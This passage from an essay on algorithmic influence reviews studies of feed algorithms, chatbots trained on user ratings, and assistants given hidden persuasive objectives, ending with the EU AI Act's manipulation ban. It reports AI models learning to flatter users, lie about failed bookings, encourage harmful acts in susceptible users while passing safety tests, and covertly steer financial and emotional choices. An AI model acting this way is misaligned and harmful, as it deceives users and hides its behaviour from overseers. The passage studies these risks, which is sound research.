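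In another experiment on X, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's feeds. This changed affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike supporters of the other party. The field results can be set side by side:

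| Study | What the researchers changed or compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off, Facebook and Instagram | No detectable change in attitudes or polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off, X | No detectable change in opinions or polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on, X | More conservative opinions, no change in polarisation |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved up or down, X | Change in polarisation |
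| Milli and colleagues | Algorithm's tweets against the newest tweets, Twitter | Worse feelings about opponents straight after reading |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions about current issues shift more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than seven weeks to change. Someone can come to disapprove of the investigations into Trump without becoming a Republican. Feelings about opponents right after reading a hostile tweet are probably even less stable, so the effect found on Twitter may have faded by the next day.

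Gauthier and colleagues asked both groups the same questions, so differences in what was measured cannot explain why switching the algorithm on changed opinions about current issues and switching it off did not. People's earlier exposure is a better explanation. Three months without an algorithm is a short time for someone who has used one for years and still follows the accounts it introduced. People who leave a platform altogether stop seeing those accounts too, and a 2018 experiment found that leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. But nobody has shown that followed accounts explain the results on Facebook and Instagram, and those platforms' algorithms may have had less political effect than X's.

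People's tendency to keep following the same accounts also complicates the Twitter study, which treated the chronological feed as reflecting their own choices. If the algorithm had already influenced whom they followed, it had partly shaped that feed too, and comparing the two feeds would understate the algorithm's influence.

A better removal test would switch people from the chronological feed to the algorithm, then switch half of them back. Researchers would hide the newly followed accounts from some of that half and leave them visible to the rest. If opinions moved back only when the accounts were hidden too, the accounts had been sustaining those opinions. Researchers could run much of this test without a platform's help, since browser extensions can already rearrange people's feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used one to test five alternative rankings with 9,386 users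 of Facebook, X and Reddit.

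## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A feed can only choose among existing posts, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. Developers train chatbots partly on how much people like the answers, so a chatbot can score better either by giving better answers or by getting people to approve of worse ones.

### How approval becomes training

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then trains the model to imitate good answers from people or other models. Next, it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

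Some training scores depend on whether an answer is correct or safe, and others on whether people like it. People cannot read every answer a chatbot writes during training, so developers ask them to compare a limited number and train a reward model to predict which answers they prefer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

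Companies can also train chatbots on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in their apps. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that these ratings cost nothing to collect and could help a company adapt its chatbot to each user.

Suppose Lena asks a chatbot about her plan to leave her job and open a café. She gives its first answers a thumbs-down and its later ones a thumbs-up. The chatbot may have improved, for instance by noticing that her budget leaves out the rent. It may have flattered her by calling the plan brave, or misled her with an invented statistic about how quickly cafés make money. Or weeks of conversation may have changed Lena, so that she now values boldness over savings. The thumbs-up looks the same in all four cases, and training on it reinforces whatever chatbot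 behavior led to it.

If the chatbot flattered or misled Lena, she still wants sound advice, but her rating no longer shows whether she got it. If the chatbot changed what she wants, her rating may accurately reflect the new want. Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot flatters its users or agrees with them too much.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this kind of training affects the people who judge the answers. They trained small models either to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, or to write computer programs. Paid evaluators judged the models' work on 250 questions per task without knowing whether it was produced before or after the training. The evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for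 each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

After the training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, although the answers were barely more likely to be correct. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

| Task and source of the training scores | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Verdicts that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, a model of people's verdicts on similar answers | 41%, 65% | 43%, 59% |
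| Reading, a model of people's general preferences between chatbots | 47%, 70% | 41%, 48% |
| Programming, whether the program passed the two easiest tests | 30%, 48% | 31%, 46% |

In the first row, the evaluators made more mistakes on the trained models' answers than they would have by guessing at random. Carelessness does not seem to be the cause, since they spent at least as long on these answers as on those from before the training. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests the evaluators thought to write.

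Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with the training. In the reading task, the reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The chatbot was given so little of the passage that it could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with a newer model and gave the full passage to both that model and the reward model. This time, training raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues had told them that the missing information was part of the design, because real judges often have limited information too.

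The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so they have not shown that people were misled less than Wen and colleagues reported. But they give good reason to doubt that ordinary training has effects this large, since a model that can find the right answer can earn approval by giving it. The original results are more relevant to questions that neither the chatbot nor the judge can check. Lena's question is partly like this, because nobody yet knows whether her café will succeed.

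### Simulated users who rewarded bad advice

Williams and colleagues studied training on users' ratings, using language models to play the users and rate the answers. The researchers decided what kinds of answers these simulated users would like. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that behaved well in nearly all of the simulated situations before the experiment.

In one set of conversations, the user wanted to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. After training, the chatbot often said the booking had succeeded, or tried to persuade the user not to travel.

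In another set, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. At first, all the users rewarded encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement and the rest rewarded sensible advice, the chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and still gave the others sensible advice.

A simplified example with 100 users, two of them susceptible, shows how this increases approval. If the chatbot gives everyone sensible advice, it gets 98 thumbs-ups. If it encourages everyone, it gets two. If it encourages only the two susceptible users and gives the rest sensible advice, it gets all 100. The company would see its approval rate rise from 98% to 100% and might think the chatbot had improved slightly. Unlike a television advertisement, a chatbot can single out susceptible users from clues in what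 they write.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original, presumably because the test questions did not resemble those users' messages.

Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also learned harmful behaviour, so the result is not limited to one small chatbot. How often this would happen in practice depends on how many real people reward harmful advice, which a simulation cannot measure. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough, and their 2% experiment supports this.

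### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI soon had a related problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse. The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of users, and the company called its explanation an early assessment, so the episode does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

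Before its release, the updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, though some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem. It relied on thumbs ratings, comparisons between answers and how much people used the model. The company had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings, so it could expect good ratings whether the answers had become more useful or just more flattering. The expert testers had less evidence, but it was more independent of the training.

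By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users seem to like the model.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. This suggests that people enjoy flattery at first and later tire of it or see through it. The idea is plausible, but OpenAI published no ratings from the same users at different times that would have tested it.

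### How people rate flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared the advice of 11 AI models with people's. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. These tests ran between March and August 2025, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones, so the figures may not hold for current chatbots.

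They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see what such advice does. In two, participants imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

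People who talked to the approving version were 25% more convinced that they had been right, measured on a seven-point scale, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical advice.

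Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some called it objective or fair, about as often as participants who talked to the critical version described that one in such words.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not include a neutral adviser, so the difference between the groups may come partly from the critical chatbot. In the live conversations, that chatbot treated every participant as having behaved badly, though some probably hadn't. It might have distorted those participants' preferences by making them more willing to apologise. A low rating from a user it wrongly blamed would also be good evidence of what that user wants. The critical advice was more justified in the imagined quarrels, where the forum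 had judged the person to be in the wrong.

The ratings could mislead a developer in two ways. Participants may have wanted good advice and mistaken agreement for it. The conversation also changed what some of them wanted to do about the quarrel, so they may have rated the advice by whether it supported a preference the chatbot had helped to create.

In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much. This is a weak test of disclosure, because the researchers didn't tell participants that the reply was designed to agree with them. Someone who learned that the chatbot would have praised almost anything she had done might reconsider whether to apologize.

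### Ratings in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. They used a Claude model to check 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for three kinds of risk: that the chatbot would distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with its own, or lead the user to act against their own values. They call these risks disempowerment potential.

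Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind. Chatbots most often put users' beliefs at risk by enthusiastically confirming what users already suspected, for example that family members or government agents were conspiring against them.

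The researchers also classified a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with at least a moderate risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. This held across subject areas, so a tendency to give better ratings when talking about personal matters can't alone explain it.

Some of the rated conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but users whose actions or value judgements had apparently been distorted gave ratings well below average. Some users regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, and said things like "it wasn't me".

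The method partly explains this difference. The researchers used regret as one sign of distorted actions and judgements, and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. Most people with a false belief kept believing it, so they had no reason to complain. A company can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but a thumbs-up, like praise from a member of Walden Two, is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

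The study cannot show that users preferred the risky answers to safer ones, because they didn't see both. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. But if users generally disliked this kind of influence when they encountered it, the risky conversations should have had worse ratings than the others, and they did not.

### Later ratings, outside judges and written principles

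After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. One way is to ask for ratings later. A traveller who thanks the chatbot for a booking will lower her rating when she gets to the airport and finds she has no ticket, and someone who regrets sending a message can say so a week later. Later ratings help when the person still wants the same thing but needs time to find out whether they got it.

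Delaying the rating helps much less when the chatbot has changed what the person wants. Someone who has come to share the chatbot's enthusiasm for risky ventures may rate it just as highly a month later. Delay could even make this problem worse, especially if the objective counts only the final rating, because the chatbot can then gain by changing the user before the rating. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and did not see significantly more harmful behaviour than with one or two. But the training was unstable, so they do not take the result as reassurance about better training methods.

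Another remedy is to have someone other than the user judge the answers. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. A stranger who reads Lena's conversation isn't proud of her café and hasn't spent weeks talking to the chatbot, so an outside judge offers some protection against both flattery and induced preferences. Williams and colleagues add that a hired judge is hard to target because the chatbot usually knows nothing about that particular person.

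Outside judges can still be misled, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators were. They also know less than Lena about what she wants. A cautious judge might mark down advice to open the café even though Lena understands the risk and would rather take it than stay in her job.

Williams and colleagues also tested using another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove conversations from the training data when it rated the chatbot's behaviour as harmful. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking conversations it led the chatbot to stop lying about failed bookings and instead talk more users out of booking, which the judge was less likely to catch. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. But it did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which could make a developer think the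 problem was solved.

A company can also write down how a chatbot should behave and train it to follow those principles. For example, it could require the chatbot to point out the main risks of a plan even if the user seems excited about it. This deals most directly with induced preferences, because a chatbot cannot change a written rule by changing the user. It also helps with flattery if someone checks whether the answers follow the rule. OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update came out, but the company had no release test for it. When Williams and colleagues gave their AI judge written principles, it did not clearly do better than judges with simpler instructions.

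Sharma and colleagues have slightly more encouraging evidence. They tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 invented prompts designed to provoke undesirable influence. A Claude model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and selecting the answers that the reward model scored highest barely changed the rate of undesirable ones. Training on these scores might therefore not push a chatbot towards such answers, as training on raw user ratings seems to, but it would not remove the ones the chatbot already gives.

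A chatbot can't learn from written principles whether Lena would rather be safe or run a café, so a company that ignored her ratings would lose useful evidence. The company could keep using her ratings for things she can easily judge, such as whether an answer was clear or too long, and rely on principles and outside tests to limit how the chatbot influences her. How well this protected her would depend on who wrote the principles, since a company that wants to sell Lena a coffee machine may not want its chatbot to mention the café's rent.

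## Chatbots that steer choices for someone else, and the European ban

Lena's chatbot flattered her because flattery had earned approval in training, and nobody in particular stood to gain from her café. But a seller, a bank or a political campaign can also instruct a chatbot to promote its interests to people who ask for advice. Researchers can study this by giving a chatbot a hidden objective and measuring how far people's choices shift towards it.

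### An assistant with a hidden objective

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 233 people. PNAS published a new version of the paper in September 2026 as "Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice".

Half of the participants made financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or a weight-loss supplement. The others decided how to handle emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each person worked through three scenarios, which described what someone needed and offered four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. The worse financial options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that cost more than the budget and one that required a subscription. The worse ways of handling an emotional problem were withdrawing,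 venting and self-blame.

Participants rated each option from 1 to 10, discussed the options with an AI assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o and had the results of the participant's personality test. The neutral assistant was told to help the user find the most suitable option. The manipulative assistant was told to steer the user away from the best option while appearing neutral. It would receive 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other inferior ones and none for the best. A third assistant had the same objective and a list of eleven tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

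The table shows the average ratings before and after the conversation:

| Assistant | Best option, financial | Promoted option, financial | Best option, emotional | Promoted option, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6.2, then 7.2 | 5.5, then 5.7 | 7.2, then 8.3 | 6.1, then 5.8 |
| Manipulative | 6.4, then 5.8 | 5.5, then 7.0 | 6.9, then 6.7 | 5.8, then 7.2 |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 6.5, then 5.2 | 5.9, then 7.6 | 7.4, then 7.1 | 6.0, then 6.6 |

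(The neutral assistant had nothing to promote, so its row shows the ratings of the options that the other two were promoting.)

In the financial scenarios, people who talked to either manipulative assistant preferred the best option at first and the promoted one by the end. In the emotional scenarios, their rating of the best option hardly fell, and they mainly missed out on the improvement that the neutral assistant produced.

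Sabour and colleagues also counted how often people's favourite changed for the worse, including changes from one inferior option to another. In the financial scenarios, this happened in about 60% of cases with the manipulative assistants and 28% with the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% and 13%. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the PNAS version reports that the manipulative assistants multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by about five to eight. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) misreported this as people choosing badly "five to eight times more often", which would be a much larger effect. If 20% of people would choose badly anyway, the odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by five gives 5 to 4, or 56% of people, which is less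 than three times as many.

Most participants still found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial scenarios, 87% said so about the manipulative assistant without the list of tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. If a company had equal numbers of these two assistants, a user's report that theirs was helpful would raise the probability that it was the neutral one from 50% to only 53%.

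The list of tactics did not reliably make the assistant more effective, so a company that wants to steer its customers may only need to give a chatbot a goal. This comparison doesn't show how the assistant without the list persuaded people, because it could have used the same tactics anyway. The list may also have made people more suspicious. In the financial scenarios, 29% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the assistant with the list without being asked about one, compared with 13% for the assistant without it.

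The people who followed the manipulative assistants also may not all have chosen badly. The person in the fitness tracker scenario has an iPhone and cares about battery life. The supposedly best tracker works best with Android phones and runs for seven days. The promoted one works smoothly with iPhones, runs for ten days and costs $10 less, but it is only available for pre-order and has no reviews. Most people should probably avoid it, but someone willing to take a risk could choose it for good reasons.

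The conversations probably changed people's beliefs about the options more than their underlying wants. The scenario specified what the imaginary buyer wanted, and the assistant changed which tracker seemed to provide it, much as Dichter's advertisements connected an existing wish for power with a car. Participants had no money at stake and did not have to live with their choices. At the end, the researchers revealed the deception and explained which options were best. Asking for a third set of ratings at that point would have been a disclosure test.

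### Two funds and one right answer

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided the argument about which option was best by making one of them pay more whatever happened. Participants set up a savings plan and chose between two funds that followed the same imaginary index. One took a small commission from every contribution and 9% of the final value. The other charged three times the commission but took only 3% at the end. The amount an investor could withdraw was:

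(contribution − commission) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

The growth term is the same for both funds, so it cannot change which one pays more. Suppose the commissions are £1 and £3. For someone who contributes £100 each time, the first two terms come to 99 × 0.91 = 90.1 for the first fund and 97 × 0.97 = 94.1 for the second, so the second fund is better whatever the growth. For someone who contributes £20 each time, the figures are 17.3 and 16.5, so the first fund is better.

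Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that 64% of people chose the better of two funds without advice. Others could consult a chatbot secretly instructed to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. In this group, 87% chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it, and 34% did when it promoted the worse one. The underlying model, GPT-5 mini, picked the better fund in 99% of test runs when the researchers asked it neutrally, so the bad advice was not due to an inability to identify the better fund.

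Because the researchers randomised which fund the chatbot promoted, they could measure how much its influence depended on being right. This comes close to applying the reasons test directly. The chatbot was more persuasive when it promoted the better fund, but it was still very persuasive when it promoted the worse one. Without advice, 36 out of 100 people would have chosen the worse fund. The chatbot corrected about two-thirds of these mistakes when it promoted the better fund. When it promoted the worse fund, it misled a little under half of the 64 who would have chosen correctly.

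Suppose a bank's chatbot always promotes fund A, which is the better fund for half of the bank's customers. If the customers behave like the participants, 87% of those who should buy A will buy it, and so will 66% of those who should buy B. A is then the better fund for 57% of the customers who buy it, only slightly more than the 50% among all customers. Without advice, the figure would be 64%. Buying B against the advice is stronger evidence, since B is the better fund for 72% of the customers who do so. A bank that cited its high sales of A as proof that customers were well served would be relying on the less informative purchases.

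Human advisers who earned £2.50 for a successful recommendation were less effective than the chatbot. When they promoted the worse fund, 49% of investors still chose the better one. Greubel and colleagues found that working financial advisers were more effective than the other human advisers, but still less effective than the chatbot. The researchers suggest that the chatbot argued more persuasively, citing its higher scores when an AI model rated the transcripts. But the rater was GPT-5 mini, which had also written the chatbot's advice and may give higher scores to text in its own style.

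### Political persuasion with true and false facts

In the largest study of persuasion by chatbots, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants said how far they agreed with a statement, talked to a chatbot that argued for it, and in most cases answered again straight afterwards.

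Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less. The most persuasive conversations were full of factual claims, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make those claims less accurate. When the researchers questioned some participants again a month later, about two-fifths of the effect remained.

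Other experiments tested chatbots that supported real candidates. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that in the United States, a chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Kamala Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections found much larger effects, in many cases up to about 10 points. The researchers concluded in *Nature* that the chatbots persuaded mainly with facts and evidence, though not all of their claims were true. Chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

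In these results, persuading people with facts overlaps with exploiting their weaknesses. A voter who changes her mind because of a true statistic at least partly passes the reasons test, even if the chatbot left out facts on the other side. If the statistic is invented, she is still thinking about evidence, but she can't assess it properly unless she can check it. A chatbot can produce dozens of claims in a few minutes, more than anyone would look up during the conversation, so it can exploit her limited time without appealing to her fears or vanity.

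Researchers can separate these kinds of influence only if they control or check what the chatbot tells people. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims, so they could compare persuasion with accuracy, but most political questions have no agreed right answer by which to judge the resulting opinions. The fund experiment has a right answer, and its randomised recommendations show how much the chatbot's influence depends on whether the recommendation is right. Neither design shows which sentence convinced a particular person. A further experiment could give one group a chatbot that uses only verified facts and another group a chatbot that uses only flattery and emotional appeals, then ask both groups to make a choice that has a right answer.

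### Writing assistants and warnings

People can also absorb opinions from a program that never openly argues with them. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant whose suggested phrases favored one side. Their posts tended to favor the same side, and so did their answers to a later survey.

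A larger study with over 2,500 participants tested whether warnings help. It appeared in *Science Advances*, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that the topics included the death penalty and fracking, and that participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's bias without their realising it. Telling participants about the bias beforehand did not prevent the shift, and telling them afterwards did not undo it.

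A participant who has written an essay against fracking now has her own arguments against it, and learning about the software doesn't refute them. Strandberg and colleagues similarly found that people's opinions shifted more after they had explained answers they never gave. Her opinion can therefore survive an explanation of where it came from, which passes the disclosure test, taken literally. It is still weak evidence of what she would have thought without an assistant if she would have written an equally convincing essay in favour of fracking with a different one.

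Disclosure also failed in the fund experiment. In one version, the chatbot belonged to the investor's bank, and investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus if the investor chose a particular fund. When this chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35% chose correctly, almost the same as without the disclosure. Greubel and colleagues cite a study by Salvi and colleagues (2026) in which chatbots promoted sponsored products, and explicitly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect of the promotion.

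More specific warnings worked much better in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the chat window labelled manipulative replies as they appeared. Users could open a label to see the manipulative passage, the name of the tactic, how it might affect them and what hidden aim it might serve. People who saw these warnings shifted their beliefs 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than people who did not.

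An investor who reads a general notice learns that the bank has an interest, but she still has to work out which of the chatbot's arguments are bad. She can't simply do the opposite of what it recommends, because the bank may be selling the better fund. A label on a particular sentence helps her decide what to discount. This may explain why the detailed warnings worked when the others didn't, although the studies also differed in topic and in how they measured influence.

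The form of the warning seems to matter too. Smith and colleagues first tried a permanent side panel that listed every tactic the chatbot had used. The 12 people who tested the panel rarely used it and found it overwhelming, so the final version used labels in the conversation and a shorter summary.

The 78% figure is probably the best that such warnings could achieve, because the researchers had written the chatbot's hidden objective and knew what to warn about. An independent program checking a company's chatbot would not have that information. The warnings could also make people reject good advice. All the participants talked to a manipulative chatbot, so testing this would require putting some of the same labels on an honest one.

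### What Article 5(1)(a) bans

The European Union has made some manipulation by AI illegal. Article 5(1)(a) of its Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break it have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It bans selling or using an AI system when all of the following are true:

1. The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
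2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
3. The system does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the Act's prohibitions in February 2025. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the prohibitions mean.

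The guidelines treat a technique as manipulative if it is designed, or objectively tends, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. They recognise that a system can learn such techniques in training without its maker intending it. A company therefore can't escape the ban just by showing that it never told its chatbot to manipulate anyone, which could matter for chatbots that learn from users' ratings to flatter them. Persuasion remains legal if the persuader is open about its aims and leaves people free to judge. The Act's preamble also says that common and lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

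The ban's requirements about behaviour and informed decisions resemble EU consumer law, which already bans business practices that materially distort what consumers do. A minor influence is not enough. The ban also requires a decision that people would not otherwise have made, so applying it means working out what they would have decided without the influence. This is hard to establish for one customer but easier for a group if the company has run an experiment with a neutral version of the chatbot.

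Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable those people are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Small harms can also add up over time.

### Applying the ban to a shop's chatbot

Suppose an online shop in the EU used the manipulative assistant from Sabour and colleagues' experiment to sell fitness trackers. The assistant pretends to be neutral while steering customers towards a product that probably doesn't exist, so it almost certainly uses a deceptive technique. The experiment's comparison with a neutral assistant is good evidence that the manipulative one distorts behaviour. By repeatedly drawing customers' attention away from the missing reviews, the assistant can impair their ability to make an informed decision, even if they can see accurate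 descriptions of all four trackers.

The case would probably depend on whether the harm was significant. A customer who pays $130 for a tracker that never arrives has lost money, but many people would not call that significant. An authority could argue that the total loss is large if the shop deceives 100,000 customers. It would have a stronger case if the weight-loss supplement were dangerous, or if an assistant encouraged a depressed person to blame herself.

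Bad investment advice can cost more. In the example with contributions of £100, the worse fund pays about 4% less than the better one. Someone who would have retired with £50,000 ends up with about £47,900 and may never find out. A court would have to decide whether a loss of £2,100 is significant harm.

The ban also leaves open what happens to the purchase, though a customer may care more about getting her money back than about whether the shop pays a fine. *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (2026) points out that people will sign contracts under the influence of manipulative AI whatever the law prohibits, and that the EU's AI Act does not apply in the United Kingdom. It therefore examines whether such contracts are valid and proposes a solution based on contract law.

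### A change of taste that harms nobody

Omar loves jazz and uses a music app with an AI assistant. The company behind the app pays lower royalties on ambient music from its own studio, so it instructs the assistant to steer him towards that music without telling him. Over a year, the assistant plays him ambient tracks when he is relaxed and jazz when he is tired, and praises his taste whenever he likes something ambient. He ends up preferring ambient music. He enjoys it as much as he used to enjoy jazz, pays the same subscription, and keeps his new taste after leaving the app.

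The assistant has plainly manipulated Omar, and he now makes choices he would not otherwise have made. But when he picks an ambient album, he knows what it sounds like and what it costs. A lawyer could argue that the assistant impaired his ability to decide while it was changing his taste, though it is hard to say which decision was uninformed. Even so, Article 5(1)(a) almost certainly allows what the company did, because nobody can point to significant harm. The guidelines treat a harm as more serious if its effects last, but this matters only if there is a harm.

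The guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people live more healthily and give up habits such as smoking. They conclude that it is not likely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. This seems right if the users came to the chatbot to stop smoking, since they would then pass the earlier-self test. But the ban's wording does not require anyone to ask what users wanted beforehand.

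The law thus protects people's decisions much better than the preferences behind them. It may allow a company to change what Omar likes for the rest of his life, even though tricking him into one expensive purchase may be illegal. Changing his tastes may even be easier to defend than the trick, because Omar will testify that he is happy with the music. Frazier could defend Walden Two the same way, since its members are healthy and pleased with what they have.

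Still, there are good reasons to keep the ban narrow. Music teachers, friends and ordinary advertisements also change people's tastes, and a ban on lasting changes in preference would threaten every app that introduces people to something new. An authority would also have to decide which of Omar's tastes were really his. Philosophers disagree on that question, and governments could easily abuse the power to answer it. Requiring significant harm gives courts something they can investigate, and companies facing fines of up to 7% of turnover need to know in advance what is illegal.

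Milder rules could cover some of what the ban leaves out. The law could require the music company to tell Omar that it earns more when he listens to its own tracks, though the experiments on disclosure suggest a general notice would have little effect. The law could also require the app to ask him how he wants his taste to develop, and forbid the assistant from secretly steering him away from his answer. This would protect his meta-preferences without requiring officials to judge his music.

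Herweg, one of the researchers behind the fund experiment, argues in a University of Bayreuth press release (2026) that transparency about the use of AI is not enough, and that providers should have to keep its advice aligned with customers' interests through monitoring and audits. An auditor could check a fund chatbot by calculating which fund pays more. Checking Omar's app would be harder, because the auditor would need to know what he would have come to like without the hidden instruction. The company could help by giving a random group of users an assistant without that instruction and comparing how their tastes and other users' tastes develop.

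## A model of an assistant that can change its user

Omar's music app changed his taste because its owner wanted to pay lower royalties. An assistant built only to please him might also change his taste. Suppose it can find Omar an album he loves on 50 evenings out of 100 if he prefers jazz, but on 90 if he prefers ambient music, because good ambient albums are easier to find. If the assistant's score is the number of evenings he enjoys, changing his taste from jazz to ambient raises it from 50 to 90.

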